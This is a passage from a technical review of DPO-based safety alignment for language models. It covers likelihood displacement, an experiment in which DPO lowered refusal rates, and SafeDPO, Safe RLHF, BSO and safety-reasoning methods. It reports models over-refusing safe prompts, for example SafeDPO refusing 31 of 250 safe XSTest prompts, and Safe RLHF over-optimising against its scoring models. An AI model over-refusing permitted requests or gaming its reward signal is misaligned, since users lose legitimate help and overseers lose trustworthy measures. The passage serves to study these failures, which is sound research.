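| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | "yes", "Yes" with a leading space |

The last row shows that an answer's probability can fall with little change in what the model says. "Yes" almost disappeared from the Llama model's answers, but the same word with different capitals or spacing replaced it. Opposite answers became more likely only when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

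Even then, the reversal was brief. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average after five training steps, but by step 25 the largest gains had moved to other spellings of "no". Opposite answers had also dropped out of the top three gainers in the other two models by then. These runs show that DPO can temporarily teach a model the reverse of the recorded preference, but not that the reversal lasts.

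### Similarity between longer responses

For responses of many tokens, the hidden embeddings matter as well as the token vectors. The model computes a new embedding before each token, from the prompt and the response so far. Razin and colleagues show that the chosen response tends to fall more when its embeddings resemble those of the rejected response. They turned this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

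$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{w,k},\; \sum_{k'} h_{l,k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{w,k} \Big\|^2$$

Here *h_{w,k}* is the embedding just before the *k*th token of the chosen response, and *h_{l,k'}* is the equivalent for the rejected one. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

The CHES score considerably simplifies the exact formula, in which each inner product between embeddings has its own coefficient that can be positive or negative. The score sets every coefficient to one, although on average only a little over 69% were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked.

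The score still predicted displacement well. Researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, then trained a separate model on each of five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and a comparison of only their final embeddings, failed to identify the pairs that caused displacement.

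The score also depends on response length. Almost all inner products between embeddings are positive in current models, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. For their work on refusals, Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version, which replaces each sum with an average. Two near-identical refusals have almost the same average embedding, so their score is close to zero. A refusal paired with a set of instructions usually scores lower.

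### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The most direct evidence against DPO on safety comes from Razin and colleagues' experiment with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. Both models already refused most harmful requests, and the researchers wanted to make them refuse more. They took 435 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and used 85% of them, about 370, for training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model classified each as a refusal or a non-refusal.

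If a pair contained one refusal and one non-refusal, the refusal became the chosen response. Otherwise, a separate reward model picked the chosen response. Because the models already refused often, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. The researchers then trained for one pass over the data with beta at 0.1.

On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates dropped by similar amounts on the test prompts. The data included nothing meant to make the models more helpful, so this was not the usual trade of safety for helpfulness.

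One of the prompts asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. In both of its original responses, which differed by only a few words, Llama declined in a sentence and offered other help, but after training it wrote the email.

When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, refusal rates fell much as they had with the full dataset, so pairs with two refusals were not the only cause. Choosing the winner of same-type pairs at random also made little difference, so how the reward model ranked refusals can't explain the result. IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the responses, lowered refusal rates too.

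Razin and colleagues prove that a single-token response loses probability when it is chosen for one prompt but rejected for a similar one. This probably affects stock refusals too, since the same sentence can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

The experiment was limited to two fairly small models and a few hundred prompts. It was also a severe test, because for each dataset Razin and colleagues chose from five learning rates, which set the size of each update, and took the highest that still lowered the loss. A lower rate might have done less damage. With batches of 32 pairs, training lasted only about a dozen updates. The single-token runs recovered from their early reversals, but they used a much lower learning rate, so we can't tell from them whether longer training would have restored the refusals.

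### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which leaves about 18 pairs. Pairs that contrast a refusal with compliance tend to have lower scores than pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses, so the filter tends to keep them.

The second remedy changes the loss by adding a supervised term, which rewards the chosen response for being probable in its own right:

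$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

λ sets the weight of this term. In the email example, with λ at 0.1, a 2-nat fall in the refusal's log-probability adds 0.2 to the loss, twice the remaining DPO loss. Lowering the harmful answer's log-probability by 23 nats and leaving the refusal's unchanged would produce the same margin without adding that 0.2. Several published variants of DPO include such a term. Another variant, DPOP, adds a penalty only if the chosen response's probability falls below its original value.

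The third remedy replaced the models' own responses with clearly distinct pairs, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal. Both came from SORRY-Bench's collection of human-labelled responses from many models.

All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability over the training pairs.

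| Training | Gemma 2B (nats) | Llama 3 8B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with a supervised term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on clearly distinct pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

These results complicate the case against the loss. Training on the filtered pairs still caused severe displacement, and the log-probability of Gemma's chosen responses fell more than three quarters as far as with the full dataset, yet the model refused more often. Adding the supervised term removed the displacement but improved refusals less. A fall in the probability of chosen refusals is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become less safe. The effect on safety depends largely on which responses gain probability, and a mixed pair, which makes a harmful answer less likely, probably shifts probability towards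 other refusals.

The supervised term raises the probability of the chosen response even when that response is harmful. If both answers in a pair are harmful, it directly trains the model to give one of them. The experiment's dataset included pairs with two non-refusals, which may partly explain why the term helped less than filtering.

The comparison is also weaker evidence for filtering than it seems. Eighteen pairs fit into a single batch, so one pass over them would be a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full dataset. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from training less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when more were kept, the fall in refusals returned. None of the main runs used an equally small random sample, which would have separated the effect of choosing good pairs from that of using few. Training on the distinct pairs also used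 a learning rate one fifth as high as in the other runs.

### Replacing the loss

Adding a term leaves the original loss in place. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, argue that the fault is in how DPO itself penalises movement away from the reference model. The usual derivation counts this movement over every response the model could write, but they prove that exactly the same loss also follows from an optimisation problem that counts it only over the responses in the dataset.

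The second problem has a worse solution. Let *t* be a response's new probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The response's contribution to the penalty is proportional to

$$f(t) = t \log t$$

which is zero at *t* = 1 but reaches its minimum at *t* = 1/e. When the sum covers all responses, no model can exploit this, because lowering some probabilities raises others and the total never drops below zero. When it covers only the two responses in a pair, a model can lower both and move the probability elsewhere without penalty. At the optimum, each recorded response keeps at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability, provided that some response outside the data has a reward at least as high.

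This does not prove that training ends up at the worse solution, only that the DPO loss does nothing to rule it out. Pipano and colleagues propose replacing *f* with ½(log *t*)², whose minimum is at *t* = 1. In the resulting loss, called SquaredPO, the margin is

$$m = \beta \left[ \frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \frac{\log t_l}{t_l} \right]$$

where *t_w* and *t_l* are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. DPO uses the logarithms alone. Dividing by *t* makes a falling chosen response much more costly. With beta at 0.1, a refusal that drops to 13.5% of its former probability subtracts 1.48 from the SquaredPO margin, compared with 0.2 from DPO's.

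The change also weakens the pressure on the rejected response once it has fallen. If the refusal stays where it is and the harmful answer falls by 3 nats, the SquaredPO margin is already 6.0 and the loss almost zero, while the DPO loss is still 0.554. SquaredPO therefore puts little pressure on the harmful answer to fall by 25 nats, disturbing other replies on the way. But a fall of 3 nats leaves the harmful answer with 5% of its former probability, which may be too much for safety. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance on general benchmarks, but they did not test refusals.

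The many other replacements for DPO may be more alike than their formulas suggest. According to *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026), a wide range of preference losses push a model in the same directions at each step and differ only in how strongly they weight each direction. On this view, a new loss has to strike the right balance between raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. Swapping DPO for another margin-based loss may achieve nothing, as the IPO result suggests.

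### Displacement without harm

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) treats displacement as a normal part of learning complex preferences rather than a defect. Before training, a model often concentrates its probability on a few typical replies, which tend to include the chosen responses. If people value many different qualities, a model that learns their preferences will spread its probability over a wider range of good replies. The typical replies must then become less likely, even though the model has improved.

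This account is plausible for general instruction-following, where a question may have thousands of good answers. It is less reassuring for harmful requests, because moving probability away from a refusal is safe only if other refusals receive it. The paper presents its link between complex preferences and displacement as a hypothesis, and its argument does not rule out the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues measured.

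Cherednichenko and Klypa, who are critics of DPO, provide stronger evidence that displacement need not make a model unsafe. When they trained Gemma 2 with DPO and with SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, the probability of chosen responses declined sharply. Yet across all their models, both methods were among the best in the comparison at preventing harmful answers. They criticised over-refusal and the quality of the text, which are different failures from the one in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

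Given these results, ordinary DPO could also be defended on the grounds that sufficiently distinct pairs avoid the failure without a new loss. Razin and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They recommend selecting pairs more carefully and don't claim that DPO generally makes models less safe. The Egida study also supports this defence, since ordinary DPO on mixed pairs made already trained models safer.

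Mixed pairs are harder to get than this defence implies, at least for developers who train a model on its own answers. As the model learns to refuse harmful prompts, more of the resulting pairs contain two refusals, the type that caused the damage. A developer can find unsafe answers by attacking the model with jailbreaks, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did, or take them from other models. But discarding the pairs with two refusals also removes the examples that could teach a model to refuse well.

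## The case for giving safety its own label alongside the comparison

A developer selecting mixed pairs has to know which responses are safe, and a comparison doesn't record that. A helpfulness comparison can favour a harmful response, and a harmlessness comparison can favour the milder of two harmful ones. Some researchers therefore want a safety label on every response. They treat safety as a constraint that each response either meets or fails, rather than a quality to trade off against others.

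Helpfulness comparisons are a poor substitute for safety labels. BeaverTails (Ji et al.) found no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness score and its safety label.

### Separate models of reward and cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version of the two-stage method with two scores instead of one. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in BeaverTails. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores.

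With *y_h* for the more harmful of two responses and *y_m* for the milder one, the cost model's loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_m)\big) - \log \sigma\big(z_h\, c(x,y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(z_m\, c(x,y_m)\big)$$

where *z* is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, which supplies the threshold that comparisons lack.

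The ideal objective is then to maximise helpfulness while forbidding every unsafe answer:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } x \text{ and every } y \text{ the model generates}$$

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible responses, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

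$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The constant *d* sets how strict the limit is. Suppose nine in ten of a model's answers have a cost of −3 and the rest have a cost of 10. The average is −1.7, so the model passes when *d* is zero, even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. Setting *d* to 2 would rule this model out, but another model could still pass by offsetting rarer harmful answers with very safe ones.

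Training adds the limit to the objective as a penalty, whose weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the model meets it. Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest fixed weights improved either safety or helpfulness but made the other worse, and the two moderate ones produced smaller gains than the adjustable weight.

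After three rounds of data collection and training, crowdworkers judged 2.5% of a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model's responses to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.1%. Two other experiments suggest that labels and comparisons work best together. When workers gave one overall preference instead of separate rankings, training made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less. Replacing the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier also improved harmlessness much less.

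### An average constraint with DPO

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, showed that DPO can solve the average-cost problem in two steps, without a reward model or a cost model. Their method, SACPO, uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Let π_r be the best model for helpfulness alone and *g* a safety score that is higher for safer responses. The best model under the constraint is then

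$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_r(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\right)$$

This has the same form as the solution behind DPO, with π_r as the reference model and β/λ in place of β. A developer can therefore train on helpfulness first, freeze the result as the new reference model, and then train on safety using β/λ. If β is 0.1 and λ is 2, the second step uses 0.05. A heavier weight on safety lets the second step move the model further.

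In theory the two steps can come in either order. They can also use different prompts, and the safety step can use labelled single responses instead of pairs if the developer replaces DPO with a method that accepts them. Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. A variant, P-SACPO, merges models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness.

SACPO still limits only average harm. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which applies an average constraint to DPO in a different way, acknowledges that its objective accounts less for variation in cost between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. Its own method requires high statistical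 confidence that the model meets that limit, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains in a review of Safe RLHF's successors.

### SafeDPO's rule for keeping, swapping and dropping pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the strict constraint. They leave the helpfulness reward of every safe response unchanged and set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. In the formula for the best possible model, the reward appears inside an exponential, and exp(−∞) is zero:

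$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\dfrac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

The best model never gives an unsafe answer, and it ranks safe answers by helpfulness in the usual way. The proof requires the reference model to give safe answers some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always possible.

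The new rewards also determine how each pair should be labelled. If both responses are safe, their rewards haven't changed, so the recorded helpfulness comparison stands. If only one is safe, its reward is infinitely higher, and the Bradley-Terry model makes it the winner with probability 1, whichever response people found more helpful. If both are unsafe, the comparison is undefined because it subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity, but the best model would give neither response.

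SafeDPO therefore keeps a pair if the more helpful response is safe, swaps the two responses if only the less helpful one is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. It needs helpfulness comparisons and safety labels but no harmlessness comparisons. The following invented dataset illustrates the rule.

| Request | More helpful response | Less helpful response | Action | Chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
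| Kill garden weeds | Method (safe) | Refusal (safe) | Keep | Method |
| Deal with a noisy neighbour | Suggests mediation (safe) | Suggests threats (unsafe) | Keep | Mediation |
| Break into an email account | Instructions (unsafe) | Refusal (safe) | Swap | Refusal |
| Make methamphetamine | Full recipe (unsafe) | Partial recipe (unsafe) | Drop | None |
| Forge a passport | Refusal with reasons (safe) | Flat refusal (safe) | Keep | Refusal with reasons |

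Ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons would favour the break-in instructions and the full recipe. Ordinary DPO on the harmlessness comparisons would correct the email pair but favour the partial recipe. Removing every pair with an unsafe chosen response would discard both pairs, including the refusal in the email pair. SafeDPO keeps the email pair and trains the model to prefer that refusal, but the methamphetamine pair provides no training signal because neither response was a refusal. SafeDPO also keeps the passport pair, which consists of two refusals, although training on such pairs lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

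SafeDPO's last ingredient is a safety margin, Δ, which makes training push harder on mixed pairs. Write *s* = 1 for an unsafe response and *s* = 0 for a safe one. With *m* for the ordinary DPO margin, the loss for a pair that has been through the rule is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - (s_l - s_w)\,\Delta\big)$$

The extra term is zero for same-type pairs, such as the weed and passport pairs, and Δ for mixed pairs, such as the neighbour and email pairs. Kim and colleagues set Δ to 10 and beta to 0.1 in their main comparison. With these settings, the weight on a mixed pair's update starts at 0.99995, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. It falls to 0.5 only after training has raised the safe response's log-probability by 100 nats relative to the unsafe one's. At that point, the weight in ordinary DPO would be less than 0.0001.

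### SafeDPO's results

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a version of the dataset with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. A reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project scored the answers, and GPT-4 judged them separately. The helpfulness scores below are scaled so that the model before preference training scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness comparisons scores 10. GPT-5.1 judged the XSTest answers, and both full and partial refusals count as over-refusal.

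| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers, cost model (%) | Safe answers, GPT-4 (%) | XSTest over-refusal (%) | Safe answers to unsafe XSTest prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.0 | 45.5 | 53.0 | – | – |
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.0 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 14.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 0.5 | 75.7 | 83.8 | 4.0 | 81.5 |
| DPO on helpfulness, unsafe chosen responses removed | 9.1 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 0.4 | 26.5 |
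| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6 | 96.1 | 2.4 | 86.0 |
| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5 | 94.1 | 1.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 12.4 | 100 |

DPO on helpfulness made the model less safe, as one would expect from the case for separate labels. Filtering out pairs with unsafe chosen responses barely helped, which suggests the swapped pairs matter a good deal. The comparison with SACPO is less controlled than the others, because Kim and colleagues used published SACPO models instead of training their own from the same starting point.

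SafeDPO also trains much faster than Safe RLHF, taking about 23 minutes compared with nearly ten hours for Safe RLHF and its reward and cost models. With the same settings, the share of safe answers stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% across models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

Most of the gain seems to come from relabelling the pairs. With Δ at zero, SafeDPO is ordinary DPO on corrected data, and it was already about as safe and as helpful as Safe RLHF. This result supports using ordinary DPO on well-chosen pairs, but choosing the pairs well requires safety labels.

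Adding the safety margin to ordinary DPO without the rule gave mixed results. On helpfulness comparisons, a Δ of 10 raised the share of safe answers from 38.6% to 51.6%. On harmlessness comparisons, it raised the share from 76.8% to 93.9%, and the model also became more helpful. Kim and colleagues call these improvements modest, but the safety gain on harmlessness comparisons closed more than four fifths of the gap to SafeDPO.

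The advantage over Safe RLHF is less certain. Five people rated two answers from each model to each of 100 questions, and labelled 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe compared with 93.2% of Safe RLHF's. They rated about half of the answers from both models helpful. For the model before preference training, they rated only 43% of answers safe but 86.8% helpful. That high helpfulness rating conflicts with the model's low scores in the automatic tests, largely because Kim and colleagues told the raters to count a direct answer to a harmful question as helpful, whereas GPT-4 tends to give such answers lower scores.

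The results also depend on the scoring model. Kim and colleagues scored the same systems with an earlier reward model and cost model that closely resemble those used to train Safe RLHF. With these models, Safe RLHF came far ahead on helpfulness and average harmlessness, but the lead disappeared under other judges. They attribute this discrepancy to over-optimisation against the training scores. SafeDPO has no reward model to exploit in this way, although its main evaluation still relies on models trained on the Safe RLHF project's annotations.

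On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, while SACPO, the next safest method, gave 28. But SafeDPO also fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF and 6 for SACPO. Kim and colleagues argue that the strict constraint causes the extra refusals, because a model trained never to give an unsafe answer will tend to avoid borderline requests, whereas an average limit allows a few unsafe answers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying only the constraint.

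### Two accounts of the safety margin

Kim and colleagues added Δ to strengthen training and then proved that it leaves the best model unchanged. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the same term from the objective itself. They replace the infinite penalty with a finite one, *C*, so that the reward of a response becomes *r*(*x*, *y*) − *C s*(*x*, *y*). Substituting this into the formula for the best model and taking the ratio for the two responses in a pair gives

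$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{C(s_w - s_l)}{\beta}\right)$$

The unknown *Z*(*x*) has cancelled, as it did for DPO. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the difference in helpfulness:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = m + C(s_w - s_l)$$

People chose the more helpful response, so the Bradley-Terry model applies to this difference. The resulting loss is −log σ(*m* + *C*(*s_w* − *s_l*)), which is SafeDPO's formula with *C* in place of Δ.

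BSO, short for Bregman Safety Optimization, is a family of losses that includes this one. It compares the odds implied by people's choices with the odds implied by the model, which are

$$R_\theta = e^{-\left(m + C(s_w - s_l)\right)}$$

It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap, at the true odds, between a convex function and its tangent at the model's odds. The gap is zero only when the two odds agree. Different convex functions give different losses, but all of these losses have the same best model. The function for logistic regression gives the loss log(1 + *R_θ*), which equals −log σ(*m* + *C*(*s_w* − *s_l*)).

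Both accounts of whether the size of the margin affects the best model are right, because they concern different data. BSO's derivation uses the original helpfulness comparisons, in which people sometimes prefer the safe response and sometimes the unsafe one. If they find the unsafe response more helpful 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, the best margin for the safe response over the unsafe one is *C* − 1, where *C* is the penalty. Raising *C* from 5 to 10 therefore raises the best margin from 4 to 9, which changes the best model.

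SafeDPO's proof uses the data after swapping, in which the safe response is always preferred. The loss for such a pair is −log σ(*m* − Δ), which keeps falling as *m* grows and never reaches a minimum. In the limit, the unsafe response has zero probability and the margin is infinite, so subtracting a Δ of 5 or 10 makes no difference. Beta also loses its usual restraining effect on mixed pairs, because widening the margin always lowers the loss further.

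In practice, a very large *C* makes training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues keep a moderate *C* in the loss and also swap and drop pairs, which they describe as a stand-in for a very large penalty. But once pairs have been swapped and dropped as if the penalty were infinite, *C* no longer sets the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Like Δ, it affects only the path that training takes. The finite-penalty derivation therefore explains where the formula comes from, but not what value of *C* to use after swapping.

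Kim and colleagues' experiment with the safety margin on unswapped helpfulness comparisons in effect tests the original derivation, because its loss is identical to BSO's logistic version with *C* at 10. In theory, such a penalty divides the odds of an unsafe answer by e¹⁰⁰, yet nearly half of the model's answers were still unsafe. The theoretical optimum is therefore a poor guide to a training run of ordinary length. This is partly because, when people prefer the unsafe response, the starting weight on the pair is only 0.00005, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Swapping the pair raises the weight to nearly 1 and trains the model to prefer the safe response.

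Path effects also explain why the size of the margin matters despite the proof. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a Δ of 50 reduced helpfulness. They suggest that a weight that stays near 1 allows the same unchecked updates that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat the word "when". On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nguyen and colleagues found the best balance with *C* at 30, while values of 40 or more made the model less safe and less helpful.

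Nguyen and colleagues prefer a non-logistic loss that lets the weight on mixed pairs grow beyond 1, at a rate set by a further parameter. They report that it produced safer and more helpful models than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO, both on this Qwen model and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Safety and helpfulness both collapsed when they raised the parameter from its best value of 0.2 to 0.6 or more. Their main evaluation measured helpfulness and the share of harmless answers on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, so it doesn't show whether BSO reduces SafeDPO's over-refusal.

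### A margin for each kind of harm

A single safety margin applies equally to all harmful requests, but a model may learn to refuse some kinds sooner than others. If a test covers 19 categories of harm equally and 3% of answers are unsafe, all the unsafe answers could be in one category, where the model would be unsafe 57% of the time.

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate constraint for each category of harm, with its own safety margin. The margin tightens while the model gives unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once the model improves. This resembles the adjustable penalty in Safe RLHF, except that good behaviour in one category can't compensate for harm in another. Some failures within a category can still go unnoticed.

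Yang and colleagues report that, on two models, their method improves overall helpfulness and harmlessness compared with six other preference-learning methods, and narrows the gap between the best and worst categories. If the margin mainly controls how hard training pushes the model, this is a sensible use for it, because training pushes hardest where the model is still failing. The method requires a category label for each harmful example, which adds another judgement that annotators can get wrong.

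### When the labels are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they rely on correct labels. This matters most for SafeDPO and the practical version of BSO, in which a label can override a human comparison. If an annotator wrongly marks the weed-killing method as unsafe because it mentions a poisonous herbicide, SafeDPO swaps the pair so that the refusal becomes the chosen response and applies the full safety margin, which trains the model to over-refuse. If the annotator wrongly marks the partial methamphetamine recipe as safe, SafeDPO no longer drops that pair and trains the model to prefer the partial recipe, again with the full margin.

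Label errors also undermine the proof that Δ makes no difference. If the data contain many copies of one mixed pair and 5% have their two safety labels reversed, the safe response no longer always wins. The loss then reaches its minimum at a finite margin, which is about 2.9 when Δ is 0 and 12.9 when Δ is 10. Scattered errors do limited damage because correct labels outnumber them. Consistent errors are more serious. If annotators mark every mention of a herbicide as unsafe, there are no correct labels to offset the error.

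Using a model to produce the labels doesn't remove the problem. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' cost model matched crowdworkers' safety labels 95.6% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the next two, after researchers had added prompts that exposed the model's weaknesses. The crowdworkers' labels are also an imperfect standard, because people disagree about what is safe.

Ordinary DPO is also vulnerable to bad data. According to *CompassDPO* (2026), unreliable pairs distort the updates from a whole batch. Separate safety labels make some errors easier to find, since a reviewer can check whether a response is safe without comparing it to another. They also correct the many pairs in which people preferred a harmful answer because it was helpful. But they can spoil other pairs, so they improve a dataset only if they fix more pairs than they spoil.

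Even a correct yes-or-no safety label leaves out how serious the harm is. SafeDPO doesn't use the severity levels that Ji and colleagues recorded in PKU-SafeRLHF, so it applies the same margin to a mildly insulting answer as to instructions for a violent crime. It also drops a pair made up of these two answers, although a harmlessness comparison would have favoured the insult.

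## The case for training an explicit safety judgement

A safety label records whether a response is safe, but not why. A model trained on labelled pairs may learn to refuse whenever a request contains an alarming word, because that rule fits much of the training data. Some researchers therefore want to train the model to state a judgement of the request before it answers, using pairs that compare right judgements with wrong ones.

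In the earlier example of a user who asks how to kill garden weeds, both responses would then begin with an assessment of the request. The chosen response would describe weeding as an ordinary task and explain how to do it. The rejected response would cite the word "kill" as a sign of harm and refuse. The pair would show the model both the refusal and the mistake that led to it.

The DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model learns from that part of the pair. If a response consists of a judgement *j* followed by an answer *a*, its log-probability is a sum:

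$$\log \pi_\theta(j, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(j \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, j)$$

The margin therefore splits in two as well. Writing δ for the change in log-probability since the start of training,

$$m = \beta \big[ (\delta_{j_w} - \delta_{j_l}) + (\delta_{a_w} - \delta_{a_l}) \big]$$

With beta at 0.1, a model can reach a margin of 2.0 by widening the gap between the two judgements by 20 nats, or by widening the gap between the two answers by 20 nats and leaving its judgement unchanged. The loss is 0.127 either way, so a low loss doesn't show that the judgement has changed. Alignment-Weighted DPO, a variant that weights the reasoning and the final answer separately, is one response to this problem.

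### Reasoning before the answer

*ERPO* (2025), retitled *SAFER* in later versions, describes a complete training method of this kind, called Ex-Ante Reasoning Preference Optimization. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples in which a chain of thought (written step-by-step reasoning) applies predefined safety rules to the request before the answer. DPO follows, using pairs that favour safe, useful and efficient replies. Further rounds of preference training then control the length of the reasoning to limit the delay before each answer.

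The DPO stage ranks correct reasoning highest, then reasoning that goes wrong but corrects itself, then reasoning that stays wrong. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account. Correct reasoning identifies the account as someone else's from the start. Corrected reasoning first treats the request as ordinary password recovery, then identifies the account as the neighbour's. Wrong reasoning treats it as password recovery throughout, and the model gives the user instructions.

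Preferring corrected reasoning to wrong reasoning teaches the model to recover from a mistake. On its own, this could also teach the model to make mistakes and then repair them, so it helps to rank reasoning that is correct from the start above corrected reasoning. A safety label on the final answer could not provide this second ranking, because both responses end in the same refusal.

The first version of the paper reports results on HarmBench requests without jailbreaks. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, attack success was 23.75% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.5% after ordinary DPO. Supervised training on the reasoning examples reduced it to 11.25%, and the full method reduced it to zero. Supervised reasoning accounts for about half of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, and preference training for the rest. The difference between 47.5% and zero can't be attributed to the preference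 pairs alone, since the full method also included the supervised reasoning.

Preference training had no measurable effect on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Attack success was 7.5% both after supervised reasoning and after the full method. All these percentages are multiples of 1.25, which suggests a test of only 80 requests. If so, preference training reduced the number of unsafe answers by nine in one model and left the number unchanged in the other.

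Supervised examples alone may provide much of the benefit. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* trains a model to draft an answer in its reasoning and check the draft for safety before replying. It reports better safety with fewer over-refusals, and finds that 500 training examples work about as well as the full dataset. The trained model can also reply carefully to someone who mentions self-harm, whereas a separate filter could only block the message. In *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, Mou, Luo and colleagues found that just guiding base models through safety reasoning with explicit self-reflection defended them against jailbreaks without making their replies worse. Their method, SaRO, trains models to reason this way.

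Researchers disagree about when the model should make its judgement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, report that the safety of reasoning models deteriorates only once the chain of thought is switched on. They want the model to decide before it starts to reason. If they are right, whatever causes the deterioration could also affect a judgement made in the middle of a long chain of thought. If the model instead drafts its answer before judging, the draft may itself contain the harmful content.

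### Preference pairs for guard models

Guard models allow a more direct test of DPO as a way to correct safety judgements, because a judgement is all they produce. They can't show whether a chat model would act on a better judgement. Three recent guard models use DPO after supervised training:

- GuardReasoner, by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, reasons about whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.
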